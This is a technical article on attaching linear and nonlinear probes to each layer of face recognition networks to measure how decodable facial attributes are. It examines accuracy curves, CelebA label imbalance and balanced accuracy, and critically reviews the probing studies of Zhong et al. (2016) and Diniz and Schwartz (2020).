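# Layer-by-layer attribute classifiers in face recognition networks

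## How an attribute classifier is attached to each layer

A face recognition network is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers, so that photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. Each training image has a label for who is in it, but none for sex, age, glasses or expression. The numbers inside the network still carry traces of these attributes. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) found that hair colour, and even image contrast, influence how these networks arrange faces relative to one another.

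One way to look for such traces is to train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the output of a single layer and measure how well it predicts an attribute such as eyeglasses. An *attribute* is any labelled property of a face or face image other than identity. A high score alone doesn't show that the network learned the attribute or that it uses the attribute to recognise people, though people tend to draw the first conclusion and often the second as well. How much a score can support depends on choices such as which faces the experimenters tested on and how they reduced a layer of several hundred thousand numbers to a manageable size.

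### From photograph to embedding

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) gives the size of every layer in Google's FaceNet system, which makes the system a convenient example. In one version, the input is an image of 220 by 220 pixels with three colour values each. The first convolutional layer slides 64 small filters across the image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of 110 by 110 positions that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. A *neuron* here is one position in one map, so the first layer has 774,400 neurons. Later convolutional layers apply new filters to the maps before them, and pooling layers in between shrink the maps by keeping one value for each small patch. The last pooling step leaves 256 maps of 7 by 7, or 12,544 values. Fully connected layers, where each output depends on all the inputs, then reduce these to 128 numbers.

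Those 128 numbers are the *embedding*. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes the distance between their embeddings and compares it with a threshold.

FaceNet learns its embedding directly, from triplets of images in which two show one person and the third shows someone else. Many other networks learn theirs indirectly, by being trained to classify people. In *VGGFace2*, Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output, to sort photographs into 8,631 named people. The last layer of such a classifier has one output per person, which makes it useless for anyone else, so Cao and colleagues took the 2,048 values from the layer before it and compared faces by the angle between these vectors. Embedding length varies widely between systems. The three matchers in *Does Face Recognition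 Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) use 2,048, 128 and 512 values, each taken from the second-to-last layer.

The part of the network that people deploy is a hidden layer, whose neurons have no labels. Developers decide which person each classifier output stands for, but nobody decides what each value of the embedding stands for, and it may not correspond to anything that has a name. One could visualize what excites each neuron and try to interpret it, but there are thousands of filters and the interpretation is subjective. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) instead choose attributes that a face network plausibly encodes, then find out which layers allow a classifier to predict them.

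### The probing procedure

In computer vision, the general method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Language researchers arrived at much the same idea around the same time; *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces their version to 2015. The method is applied to faces as follows.

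1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay exactly as identity training left them, and no error signal from the probe flows back into it.
2. Run a set of faces with known attributes through the network and store what one chosen layer puts out for each face. Storing matters in practice: Alain and Bengio could push about 100 images a second through a ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 stored outputs a second from disk.
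3. Turn the stored output into a single vector per face, by flattening the feature maps into one long list or by pooling them.
4. Train a probe to predict the attribute from that vector.
5. Score the probe on faces that played no part in its training.
6. Repeat with a fresh probe for every other layer, and plot the scores against depth. The result is the *accuracy curve* for that attribute.

An attribute is *decodable* from a layer if a probe can predict it for new faces from that layer's activations, whether or not the network uses it.

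Experiments differ most in step 3. Flattening keeps every value, including where on the face each filter responded. But Diniz and Schwartz worked with layers of more than 800,000 values, and a probe with a weight for each value can fit a few thousand training faces perfectly, whatever the labels are. Averaging each feature map to one number avoids this but discards position. If a filter responds to dark horizontal edges, for example, its average may not distinguish a hat brim from a moustache. *Position* (2026), which runs the method in reverse and looks for identity in the layers of age estimators, uses average pooling throughout. It also trains an attention pooler, which learns how much weight to give each location, on the final layer to check whether averaging had diluted any information.

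A third option is to keep a random part of the layer. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) randomly picked 11 of a layer's 1,024 maps. Each map was 14 by 14, so this reduced about 200,000 values to 2,156. They used the same 11 maps for every attribute, which lets attributes be compared within the layer. Comparing layers is harder, because a bump in the accuracy curve can come from the sampling. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random values per layer in one experiment, although some layers had only about 4,000 values and another had 426,320, and they conceded that they had found no fair solution.

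Step 5 has a problem specific to faces. A network trained to recognize identity gives similar embeddings to all photographs of one person. If photographs of the same woman are in both the probe's training set and its test set, the probe can get her sex right just because the new embedding is close to the old ones. The test set therefore has to contain different people from the training set, not just different photographs.

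### Why the probe is kept weak

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the vector h from the layer, computes a score s = w·h + b, which is a weighted sum of the values in h plus a constant b, and predicts "eyeglasses" when s is above zero. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score to a probability. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labelled faces. The probe can succeed only if a flat boundary separates the vectors of faces with glasses from those of faces without. With the usual training loss, every local optimum is also a global one, so poor performance is unlikely to be an accident of training.

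A nonlinear probe is a small network, typically with one or two hidden layers, that can learn curved boundaries. It often scores higher than a linear probe, but it is harder to tell how much of the score is due to the probe itself. For example, a probe as large as a full attribute recognition network would predict eyeglasses very well from raw pixels. That score would provide no information about the face recognition network, which would not yet have processed the pixels.

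Alain and Bengio give the underlying reason in terms of mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Each layer computes its output from the layer before. It can lose information about an attribute A but it cannot add any, so that along a simple chain of layers

I(A; next layer) ≤ I(A; this layer).

By the data processing inequality, computation on a photograph cannot add information about the attribute. An ideal probe, with unlimited power and unlimited training faces, would therefore do at least as well on the photograph as on any layer's output, and its accuracy could only stay flat or fall with depth. Real accuracy curves often rise because deeper layers can arrange the same information so that a simple rule can read it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the file's raw bytes printed as text. The bytes contain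 at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. A weak probe measures how easily the attribute can be read from each layer, which is what the network's processing improves.

Experiments support caution about strong probes, though they were done on language models. Belinkov describes a test by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes randomly assigned labels that could only be memorised. They subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one and called the difference *selectivity*. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low, so part of the nonlinear probes' accuracy may have come from memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues, in Belinkov's account, argue instead for using the most powerful probe available to measure how much information a layer holds. That seems right for their question, which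 matters if the concern is what an attacker could extract from a stored embedding. A weak probe is better for finding out what a layer has made easy to read, but its results can still mislead. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a large enough set of random features also allows a linear readout.

### Depth and the untrained attribute

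Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the same classes that their networks had been trained to recognize. Their clearest example is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories. A linear probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% about halfway through the network, and 31% after the last block. Across the 16 blocks, the error rose only once, by one percentage point. They found this regularity surprising, since training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, and the improvement at earlier layers is a by-product.

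They also noted that probes can be fit to other labels, as the face experiments do. For these labels, there is not the same reason to expect accuracy to rise steadily from layer to layer. Identity training favors layers that separate people. Separating men from women helps with this, because a person's sex does not change between two photographs. A smile can change from one photograph to the next, so a network would match faces better if it ignored smiles.

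In *MOON*, Rudd, Günther and Boult (2016) disputed a claim by Liu, Luo and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, that identity training implicitly teaches a network about attributes. They doubted this for attributes such as smiling, which such a network should learn to disregard. Liu and colleagues' comparison partly supports this doubt. Immediately after identity training, they predicted attributes from the network's last fully connected layer and from the two convolutional layers below it. The last layer did best for sex and race. It did worse than the layers below for attributes such as expressions and hats, but the network was still far from ignoring them.

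An attribute can also be easiest to recover at an intermediate layer. *AttriBE* (2026) studies networks that recognise people by their bodies, and estimates mutual information instead of measuring probe accuracy. In all the networks examined, yaw, the angle by which a person is turned to the left or right, became easier to recover through the early layers, peaked at intermediate depth and declined in the final block. Body mass index became more prominent in the deeper layers. Although these networks recognise bodies rather than faces, the results show that an attribute a network was not trained to predict need not follow the pattern of the trained classes.

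### CelebA, and accuracy that means nothing

A probe needs labelled faces, and for yes-or-no attributes much of this work gets them from CelebA, which Liu and colleagues assembled from photographs of celebrities. *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017) gives its size as 202,599 images of 10,177 people. A professional labelling company marked each image for 40 attributes, including Male, Young, Smiling, Eyeglasses, Wearing Hat, Pointy Nose and Blurry. The standard division puts about 8,000 people in the training set, 1,000 in the validation set and 1,000 in the test set. No person appears in more than one set, so using this division avoids the trap in step 5.

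The labels are badly skewed, however. Few CelebA faces are bald or wear a hat, and most count as young. This spoils the ordinary meaning of accuracy. *Chance*, for a yes-or-no attribute, is 50%, the score of a coin toss. The *majority guess* is to give the commoner answer every time without looking at the face, and its score equals the share of the commoner class. According to *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Imbalanced Data Classification* (2019), that share exceeds one half by as much as 48 points in CelebA, so on the most lopsided attribute the majority guess is about 98% accurate. (For an attribute on a scale, such as age in years, the equivalent is to predict the average age for everybody.)

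The usual repair is *balanced accuracy*. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) recommends it where the classes are unequal. Take the share of correct answers among faces that have the attribute, take the share among faces that lack it, and average the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (correct positives / all positives + correct negatives / all negatives).

The majority guess gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so it scores 50% here however rare the attribute is.

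Suppose someone probes three layers of a network for sex and for hats, and tests each probe on 1,000 face images. Half the images show men, and only 120 show someone wearing a hat.

| Layer (invented data) | Sex: accuracy | Hats found, of 120 | Bare heads found, of 880 | Hat: accuracy | Hat: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 0 | 880 | 88% | 50.0% |
| Middle | 86% | 90 | 790 | 88% | 82.4% |
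| Last | 96% | 30 | 850 | 88% | 60.8% |

Accuracy is misleading for rare attributes such as hats. The hat probe scores 88% at every depth, which is higher than the sex probe scores in the first two layers. But the early hat probe never detected a hat, and it scores 88% only because 88% of the people in the test set are bareheaded. A probe can predict hats fairly well from the middle layer but poorly from the last, and accuracy doesn't show this difference. Sex doesn't have this problem because the two classes are equal in size, so always guessing the same class scores only 50%. Results for rare attributes are also noisier. The test set has only 120 hats, so the middle layer's hit rate of 75% could vary by about four points either way depending on which hats were included.

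Balanced accuracy corrects only the scoring, so a probe trained on skewed data may still learn to predict the majority class even when the layer's features would support a better classifier. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, found this problem in a full attribute network trained on CelebA without rebalancing. For Oval Face, Pointy Nose and Big Lips, where roughly a quarter of the faces are positive, the network misclassified more than half of the positive faces. For Bushy Eyebrows and Blurry, they mapped which parts of the image contributed to the majority-class prediction and found none, and they attribute the prediction to the constant b. A linear probe has the same constant and can fail in the same way.

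Zhang and colleagues fixed this by weighting errors on the rarer class more heavily. With hats on 12% of training faces, their formula would multiply each error on a face with a hat by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. In their experiment, the weighting brought every error rate on both classes below 50%. Diniz and Schwartz get a similar effect by sampling equal numbers of faces with and without each attribute, both to train the probe and to measure the accuracy curve. Random guessing and always guessing the more common class then both give 50% accuracy, which is also the baseline for balanced accuracy. However, accuracy on these samples is not comparable with plain accuracy on the ordinary CelebA test set, where 80% may be good for one attribute and worse than always guessing the more common class for another.

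## Zhong, Sullivan and Li, 2016, on which layer predicts attributes best

In 2015, researchers usually predicted attributes from a face recognition network using features from its top layers. Those layers were best for recognising people, and there was reason to think they described the face as a whole. According to *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014), covering part of a face hardly changed which neurons were active, perhaps because neurons in higher layers respond to global features rather than small local ones.

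Liu and colleagues had also found what looked like attributes in the top layer. They trained a network called ANet to tell apart 8,000 celebrities, using about 160,000 photographs and no attribute labels. For single neurons in the last hidden layer, they grouped face images by whether the neuron's response was high, medium or low, then averaged the faces in each group. For one neuron, the average face changed smoothly from one sex to the other. Other neurons followed race, age, hair colour, or the shape of the face or eyes. This is the main basis for their claim that identity training implicitly teaches a network about attributes. However, the method relies on people to name what changes between the average faces, and a neuron can produce convincing averages even if its response is a wrong guide to the attribute in many individual faces.

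The earlier comparison of layers suggested that the top layer does not always predict attributes best, since expressions and hats were easier to predict from lower layers. But it covered only three layers, and its plots showed only eight attributes. Zhong, Sullivan and Li, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tested all 40 CelebA attributes.

### The network and the layers

In two 2016 papers, Zhong, Sullivan and Li compared how well different layers of a network predict face attributes. *Face Attribute Prediction Using Off-the-Shelf CNN Features* compares the last convolutional block of a convolutional neural network (CNN) with the two fully connected layers above it. *Leveraging Mid-Level Deep Representations For Predicting Face Attributes in the Wild* adds earlier layers, comparing five convolutional layers and the same two fully connected ones. Both papers came out three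 years before Dhar and colleagues described their own study as the first to investigate attributes in internal layers.

The main network in both papers copies the convolutional layers of FaceNet, with a smaller input of 112 by 112 pixels. The last convolutional block produces 256 feature maps of 7 by 7, and two fully connected layers of 512 values each follow it. Zhong and colleagues trained the network to classify about 10,000 people using 350,000 photographs from WebFace, a public collection. It was 97.5% accurate at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, which they considered comparable to the accuracy of the kind of network Liu and colleagues had used.

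They shrank the convolutional layers by pooling. In the off-the-shelf paper, they reduced each map in the last block to a 3 by 3 grid by keeping the strongest response in each region, which left 2,304 values per face. They also made a version that keeps only the strongest response in each map, which leaves 256 values that show which patterns are present but not where they are.

In the mid-level paper, Zhong and colleagues pooled in two steps. For example, the maps in the second convolutional layer are 28 by 28. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 reduces each map to 7 by 7, and taking the maximum over overlapping windows of 3 by 3 reduces it to 3 by 3. Every convolutional layer ends up with the same grid, so position information is equally coarse in all of them. In both papers, they also ran each face's mirror image through the network and averaged the two results. The probe therefore gets the same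 input for a face and its reflection, but none of the 40 attributes depends on telling left from right.

Zhong and colleagues trained a separate probe for each attribute at each layer. The probes were linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They tested the probes on CelebA and on LFWA, a smaller dataset that Liu and colleagues made by labelling the same 40 attributes in 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people.

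### The middle layers came out ahead

The mid-level paper gives these average accuracies over the 40 attributes on the two test sets. C2 to C6 are the convolutional layers from lowest to highest, and F1 and F2 are the fully connected layers.

| Layer | CelebA | LFWA |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 89% | 83% |
| C3 | 90% | 86% |
| C4 | 90% | 86% |
| C5 | 90% | 86% |
| C6 | 90% | 85% |
| F1 | 87% | 82% |
| F2 | 88% | 81% |

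Zhong and colleagues conclude that accuracy increases along the convolutional layers. This is true on CelebA, but nearly all of the increase comes immediately after C2. On the CelebA training set, for which they give an extra decimal place, average accuracy was 89.8% at C2, then 91.3%, 91.3%, 91.4% and 91.5% in the later convolutional layers, before falling to 90.0% and 89.2% in the fully connected layers. On LFWA, accuracy had already dropped slightly by C6. I would describe this as a plateau, with lower accuracy before and after it.

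For some attributes, the differences are much larger than the averages. The middle layers beat the last layer by almost 20 percentage points on attributes that involve mouth movement. On 13 of the 40 attributes in the off-the-shelf paper, some other set of features beat the last layer by at least five points.

Zhong and colleagues then picked the best layer for each attribute. In the mid-level paper, a fully connected layer was best for only four attributes on CelebA and one on LFWA. The off-the-shelf paper repeated this on CelebA with four other networks, two based on the deeper VGG design. A fully connected layer was best for seven, nine, one and two attributes in those networks.

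There are two reasons not to take these counts too literally. First, Zhong and colleagues chose the CelebA layers by accuracy on the training set, and they don't mention holding out any of those faces. Second, the convolutional layers gave the probe between 1,728 and 3,456 values per face, against 512 for a fully connected layer, and a probe with more inputs can fit its training faces more closely. The convolutional layers still lead in the table's averages, though, which come from test faces.

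The counts also depend on which attributes are on the list. Liu and colleagues found that the top layer was best at predicting sex and three racial categories, but CelebA has no labels for race. Most of its 40 attributes concern hair, makeup, accessories, expression or the shape of a single facial feature. If the list had included more attributes that stay the same throughout a person's life, the top layers might well have been best for more of them.

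### Why the two papers report different averages

With the best layer chosen for each attribute, average accuracy was 86.6% on CelebA and 84.7% on LFWA in the off-the-shelf paper, and 89.8% and 85.9% in the mid-level paper. The larger choice of layers in the mid-level paper doesn't explain its higher accuracy on CelebA. The off-the-shelf paper had already tested the last convolutional block, C6, on a 3 by 3 grid, and that block averaged 86% there and 90% in the mid-level paper. Choosing a separate layer for every attribute did no better than using C6 for all of them.

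The scoring probably changed. In the off-the-shelf paper, Zhong and colleagues reported balanced accuracy. The mid-level paper doesn't define its measure, but the results look like plain accuracy:

| CelebA attribute | Off-the-shelf paper | Mid-level paper |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92% | 92.1% |
| High Cheekbones | 87% | 86.1% |
| Attractive | 82% | 80.8% |
| Blurry | 87% | 96.2% |
| Pale Skin | 85% | 96.7% |
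| Wearing Necklace | 73% | 85.8% |

Scores stayed about the same or fell slightly for Smiling, High Cheekbones and Attractive, which each apply to roughly half of CelebA faces. They rose by nine points or more for Blurry, Pale Skin and Wearing Necklace, which apply to few faces. There is no obvious reason for better features to help only with rare attributes, but a switch from balanced to plain accuracy would produce this pattern. The smaller rise on LFWA is also uneven, with about a third of the increase in the average coming from Pale Skin, which went from 73% to 89.1%.

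This matters for the claim that the mid-level features beat the best system of the time. Liu and colleagues' full system, trained on attribute labels as well as identities, scored 87% on CelebA and 84% on LFWA. The off-the-shelf paper says it follows their evaluation protocol, and its CelebA score was just below theirs. If the mid-level paper used plain accuracy, its lead of nearly three points on CelebA may come from the difference in scoring. Some of its scores would also be poor. The 70.6% for Oval Face, for example, is about what always guessing the more common label would score.

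The papers also split CelebA differently. The mid-level paper used the standard division. The off-the-shelf paper drew its training and test sets at random from the whole dataset, with up to 20,000 training images per attribute, so photographs of one person could easily end up in both. This is a real flaw, but it probably doesn't explain why the convolutional layers predicted attributes best. The fully connected layers should gain most from having the same person in both sets, because they are best at recognising people.

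### Is it spatial detail?

Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that convolutional layers preserve where on the face each filter responded, while fully connected layers mix all positions together. To tell whether a mouth is open, a probe needs information from around the mouth. With a 3 by 3 grid, it can put its weight on the cells that cover the mouth and ignore the rest.

The best evidence for this comes from the version with one value per map. It uses the same filters from the same layer, but average accuracy on CelebA fell from 86% to 82%, the same as for the last fully connected layer. On LFWA it fell from 85% to 81%. So the filters in the last convolutional block had no advantage once the position of their responses was removed.

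Removing the grid also cut the number of values from 2,304 to 256, which could lower accuracy by itself. The other networks in the off-the-shelf paper suggest that the number of values isn't the main reason. A FaceNet-style network with fully connected layers of 1,024 values, twice the usual length, and a VGG-style network with 4,096 both still had a two-point gap between the last layer and the best features. The gap shrank to one point for VGG-Face, a public network that takes larger images of 224 by 224 pixels. Zhong and colleagues credit the extra detail in those images, but VGG-Face also had different training data, so the cause is uncertain.

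The off-the-shelf paper gives a second explanation, which is that most of these attributes do little to identify a person, so a layer that specialises in identity is less likely to represent them. The two explanations often predict the same results. For example, an open mouth, narrow eyes and bags under the eyes each occupy a small part of the face, and each can differ between two photographs of one person. The convolutional layers predicted all three much better than the fully connected layers did, which fits both explanations.

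Blurry and Pale Skin are more useful for telling the explanations apart. The convolutional layers were much better at predicting these attributes too, but blur usually affects the whole image and pale skin the whole face, so a probe shouldn't need the location of a filter's response to detect them. But both vary with the camera and the lighting, and a network that recognises people should learn to ignore that variation.

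Bald is the one attribute that Zhong and colleagues name as best predicted from a fully connected layer. Baldness shows at the top of the head, so a grid of positions should help, but it also tends to persist between photographs and narrows down who someone could be, so the result fits the identity explanation better. The evidence is weak, because they detected no loss in accuracy when they used convolutional features for Bald instead. Still, together with Blurry and Pale Skin, it suggests that convolutional features usually do better partly because they keep spatial detail and partly because identity training encourages the top layers to ignore some information.

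### A method for prediction

Zhong and colleagues wanted one network that could both recognise people and predict their attributes well, without the extra computation of training a second network on attribute labels. Using convolutional features also let them skip the fully connected layers, which take a lot of computation and fix the size of the input image. When they doubled the input size, accuracy for Bags Under Eyes rose from 82.2% to 83.5%.

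These scores have since been surpassed. Diniz and Schwartz list MOON, the attribute network that Rudd and colleagues published in the same year, at 90.9% on CelebA, and a later network called AttCNN at 91.0%. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* describes later networks built specifically for attributes, some of which locate the relevant part of the face while others model how attributes are related.

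The mid-level paper concludes that networks trained to classify faces "have implicitly learned many semantic concepts". To support this, Zhong and colleagues needed an *untrained-network baseline*, the accuracy of the same probes on the same network with random weights, but they didn't measure one. Without it, we can't tell whether a feature is useful because of identity training or because almost any set of filters would have provided it, though this doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict attributes. The need for a baseline is clear from C2, which comes after only a few layers of processing but averaged 89% on CelebA, higher than either fully connected layer. A hat changes the top of a photograph so much that random filters would probably respond to it too. Zhong and colleagues also didn't remove an attribute from the features to see whether the network became worse at recognising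 people, so their results don't show whether it uses any of the 40 attributes.

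## Diniz and William Robson Schwartz, 2020, on accuracy at every layer of a ResNet50

Diniz and Schwartz attached probes to every convolutional layer of a ResNet50 and started from each layer's full output, with every filter at every position. Their accuracy curves have about 50 points each, enough to show how accuracy changes within a single block of layers. Zhong and colleagues compared at most seven layers of a network, and they shrank each convolutional layer's output to a small grid before training a probe on it.

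They trained six copies of the network on the VGGFace2 identities, each from different random starting weights, and averaged the six curves. The ResNet50s were competent face recognition networks, reaching 92.4% accuracy on VGGFace2's own identification test. Diniz's 2020 master's thesis, *Representação de Atributos Faciais nas Camadas, Canais e Neurônios de Redes Neurais*, describes the same experiments in more detail and repeats them on MobileNetV2 and VGG16.

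For each of the 40 CelebA attributes, Diniz and Schwartz drew 2,048 faces to train the probe and 6,144 to measure its accuracy. Half the faces in each sample had the attribute. They drew both samples from one pool, so photographs of the same person could appear in both. They used the same faces for all six networks, so averaging the results reduces the effect of differences between networks but not the sampling error from the choice of faces. That error is small here, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 6,144 faces has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

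### Why they compressed each layer

The first convolutional layer of a ResNet50 produces 64 maps of 112 by 112, or 802,816 values per face. At four bytes per value, 2,048 faces take up 6.6 gigabytes. CelebA's whole training set has about 162,000 images, according to *Improving Facial Attribute Prediction using Semantic Segmentation* (2017), and would take up about 520 gigabytes. Diniz and Schwartz couldn't fit that in memory, which is why their samples are small.

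The classifier has too little training data, which is a worse problem than memory. Diniz and Schwartz used quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which estimates how every pair of inputs varies together, separately for faces with and without the attribute. With 802,816 inputs, QDA must estimate about 322 billion numbers per class from 1,024 faces, compared with 36 numbers per class for eight inputs.

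Diniz and Schwartz used partial least squares (PLS) to reduce 802,816 values to eight. PLS uses the labels to find weighted sums of neurons that have a high covariance with the attribute. Principal component analysis, the best-known method, keeps the directions in which faces differ most, but those might reflect lighting or pose, and the compression could discard eyeglasses altogether. Diniz and Schwartz ran PLS separately for each attribute and each layer, so the eight values they kept for Bald didn't also have to describe Gray Hair. They avoided attaching a small convolutional network because it would have been too strong a probe.

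### Partial least squares by hand

Label each face +1 if it has glasses and −1 if it doesn't, and subtract from each neuron its average activation over all the faces. PLS gives each neuron a first weight proportional to its covariance with the label, which means multiplying the neuron's value by the label for each face and adding up the results. If half of the n faces have glasses, this sum is

n/2 × (average activation with glasses − average activation without).

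For a balanced yes-or-no label, the first weight vector is the difference between the two class averages, multiplied by a constant. The general algorithm, NIPALS, starts from random numbers and repeats its steps until the weights stop changing. With a single label per face, it reaches that vector on the second pass.

Here is an example with four images and three neurons.

| Image (invented data) | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | First score | What is left of A, B, C | Second score |
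|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, glasses | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, glasses | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1, 1, −1 | 3 |
| 3, no glasses | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1, −1, 1 | −3 |
| 4, no glasses | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The three neurons average 5, 3 and 2 over the images with glasses, and 3, 1 and 2 over the images without. The differences are 2, 2 and 0, so we can take the first weights to be 1, 1 and 0. (NIPALS would rescale them to a vector of length one, but this makes no difference to what follows except the size of the scores.)

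An image's first score is the weighted sum of its deviations from the overall averages of 4, 2 and 2. Image 1 deviates by 3, 1 and 1, so its score is 3 + 1 = 4. The other scores are 0, 0 and −4. This component separates images 1 and 4 correctly but gives images 2 and 3 the same score, although only one of them has glasses. Neuron B by itself would have separated all four images correctly. PLS gives A the same weight as B because A's class averages are as far apart as B's, and it doesn't account for how much A varies among faces with the same label.

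The next step, *deflation*, removes what the first score explains. Each neuron gets a coefficient, which is how much it tends to rise when the score rises by one. The coefficient is the sum over all images of the neuron's deviation times the score, divided by the sum of the squared scores, which is 16 + 0 + 0 + 16 = 32. For neuron A this gives (3 × 4 + (−3) × (−4))/32 = 0.75, and for B and C it gives 0.25. Deflation then subtracts the coefficient times each image's score from the neuron's deviation for that image. For image 1, neuron A has 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0 left, and B and C also have 0 left. Images 2 and 3 had scores of zero, so their deviations don't change.

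The second component applies the same rule to what is left after the first. The class averages are now −½, ½ and −½ with glasses and ½, −½ and ½ without, so the weights are −1, 1 and −1. The second scores are 0, 3, −3 and 0, and they separate the two images that the first component confused. Neuron C now has a nonzero weight, even though its average activation is the same with and without glasses. It helps because it tracks the part of neuron A's variation that is unrelated to glasses.

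The second score is −0.25A + 1.75B − C in terms of the original deviations. Each score is still a weighted sum of the layer's activations, however many rounds of deflation came before it. Diniz and Schwartz computed eight components, which for the largest layers meant fitting 6.4 million weights to 2,048 faces.

### Why the whole probe isn't linear

PLS is linear, but QDA isn't. QDA models the eight scores of the faces with glasses as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and its own spread in each direction, and does the same for the faces without glasses. It then assigns a new face to the class whose cloud makes the face's scores more probable. The boundary between the clouds is flat, as it would be for a linear probe, if they have the same shape, and curved if they don't.

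Suppose there is only one score. It averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 without glasses and 3 with them. QDA would predict glasses for any score above 1.57 or below −1.57, and would be right about 74% of the time. A linear probe can use only one threshold, so it would be right at most 62% of the time.

Diniz writes that the nonlinearity slightly improves accuracy and that he expected any other simple classifier to give similar results, but he doesn't report a comparison. The classifier seems unlikely to memorise the training faces, since QDA estimates only 44 numbers per class. The PLS step before it could overfit much more easily.

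### The accuracy curves

For most attributes, accuracy levels off or rises gently after the first few layers. Diniz reports that it starts at about 80% for most of them, but lower for Young, for wavy and straight hair, and for the shape of the nose, lips and face. Accuracy for Male is among the highest from the beginning, which surprised him because he expected only the deeper layers to represent such an abstract attribute. He suggests that the early probes relied on simpler cues correlated with sex, such as thick eyebrows or facial hair.

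Diniz and Schwartz offer two explanations for the early plateau. One is that the early layers, usually described as detecting edges and textures, already represent something meaningful about the face. The other is that these layers have so many values that any collection of shallow features would predict simple attributes. Diniz's comparison with an untrained network supports the second explanation for the first layers, but the researchers were puzzled that gray hair would then be so much easier to predict than brown hair.

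In the thesis, accuracy for brown hair stays roughly 10 to 20 percentage points below accuracy for the other hair colours at nearly every depth. Diniz suggests that the face recognition training data might be biased or that people with brown hair might have more varied hairstyles, and he worries that the network could neglect some ethnic groups. But networks trained on the attribute labels have the same difficulty. The error rates that Zhang and colleagues report for their rebalanced network correspond to a balanced accuracy of 96% for gray hair, 94% for blond, 89% for black and 84% for brown. The accuracies of Diniz and Schwartz's probes follow the same order. Brown is probably just a harder label, since its borders with black and blond are vague. So the difference between gray and brown hair isn't a reason to reject the second explanation, and it is weak evidence of bias in the face recognition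 network.

Accuracy falls with depth for five attributes that vary between photographs of the same person: Smiling, Mouth Slightly Open, Blurry, Pale Skin and Narrow Eyes. Diniz and Schwartz say that Pale Skin mostly marks brighter photographs of people with fair skin, and Diniz describes Narrow Eyes as a label for squeezing the eyelids together, not for the shape of the eyes. Diniz and Schwartz interpret the fall as a sign that deeper layers are more robust to brightness, blur and mouth position.

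This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' results and helps explain them. In their networks, mouth attributes were much harder to predict from the fully connected layers, possibly because those layers mix positions together. A ResNet50 has no fully connected layers before its output, and its convolutional layers keep a grid of at least 7 by 7, finer than the 3 by 3 grid from which Zhong and colleagues predicted mouth attributes well. Lost position information is therefore unlikely to explain a decline across these layers. Identity training is a better explanation, though the maps get coarser with depth, which could also contribute.

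Because eyeglasses and hats are so easy to predict, Diniz and Schwartz also conclude that the network uses them to recognise people, but a probe's accuracy can't establish this.

### The best layer for each attribute

To compare the probes with systems trained on attributes, Diniz and Schwartz chose the layer with the highest validation accuracy for each attribute and tested its probe on CelebA's standard test set. The probes averaged 83.1% accuracy. Diniz and Schwartz then replaced the identity output of the same six networks with outputs for all 40 attributes and continued training on the attribute labels. The resulting *multitask* networks averaged 90.2%.

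The table adds the majority guess, calculated from the attribute shares that Zhang and colleagues give for the CelebA training set. The shares in the test set differ slightly.

| Attribute | Majority guess | Best layer | Multitask network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 58.1% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Smiling | 52.0% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Eyeglasses | 93.5% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Wearing Hat | 95.1% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
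| Brown Hair | 79.6% | 74.0% | 86.2% |
| Blurry | 94.9% | 83.4% | 95.2% |
| Narrow Eyes | 88.4% | 71.3% | 85.6% |
| Oval Face | 71.7% | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Wearing Necklace | 87.9% | 62.7% | 86.2% |
| Average of all 40 | 80.6% | 83.1% | 90.2% |

The probes do well on Male and Smiling. Their accuracy is within a percentage point of a network trained for the task, while always guessing the more common answer would be right only slightly more than half the time. They also do well on eyeglasses and hats, where they make far fewer errors than the majority guess. But on 24 of the 40 attributes, the best layer is less accurate than the majority guess, and its average accuracy across all 40 is only 2.5 points higher.

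The probes may still have found something. Diniz and Schwartz trained them on balanced samples but tested them on the ordinary test set, where most attributes are rare. A probe trained this way predicts rare attributes too often to score well on plain accuracy. So many test faces lack the attribute that even a modest rate of false alarms lowers accuracy more than finding every positive face could raise it.

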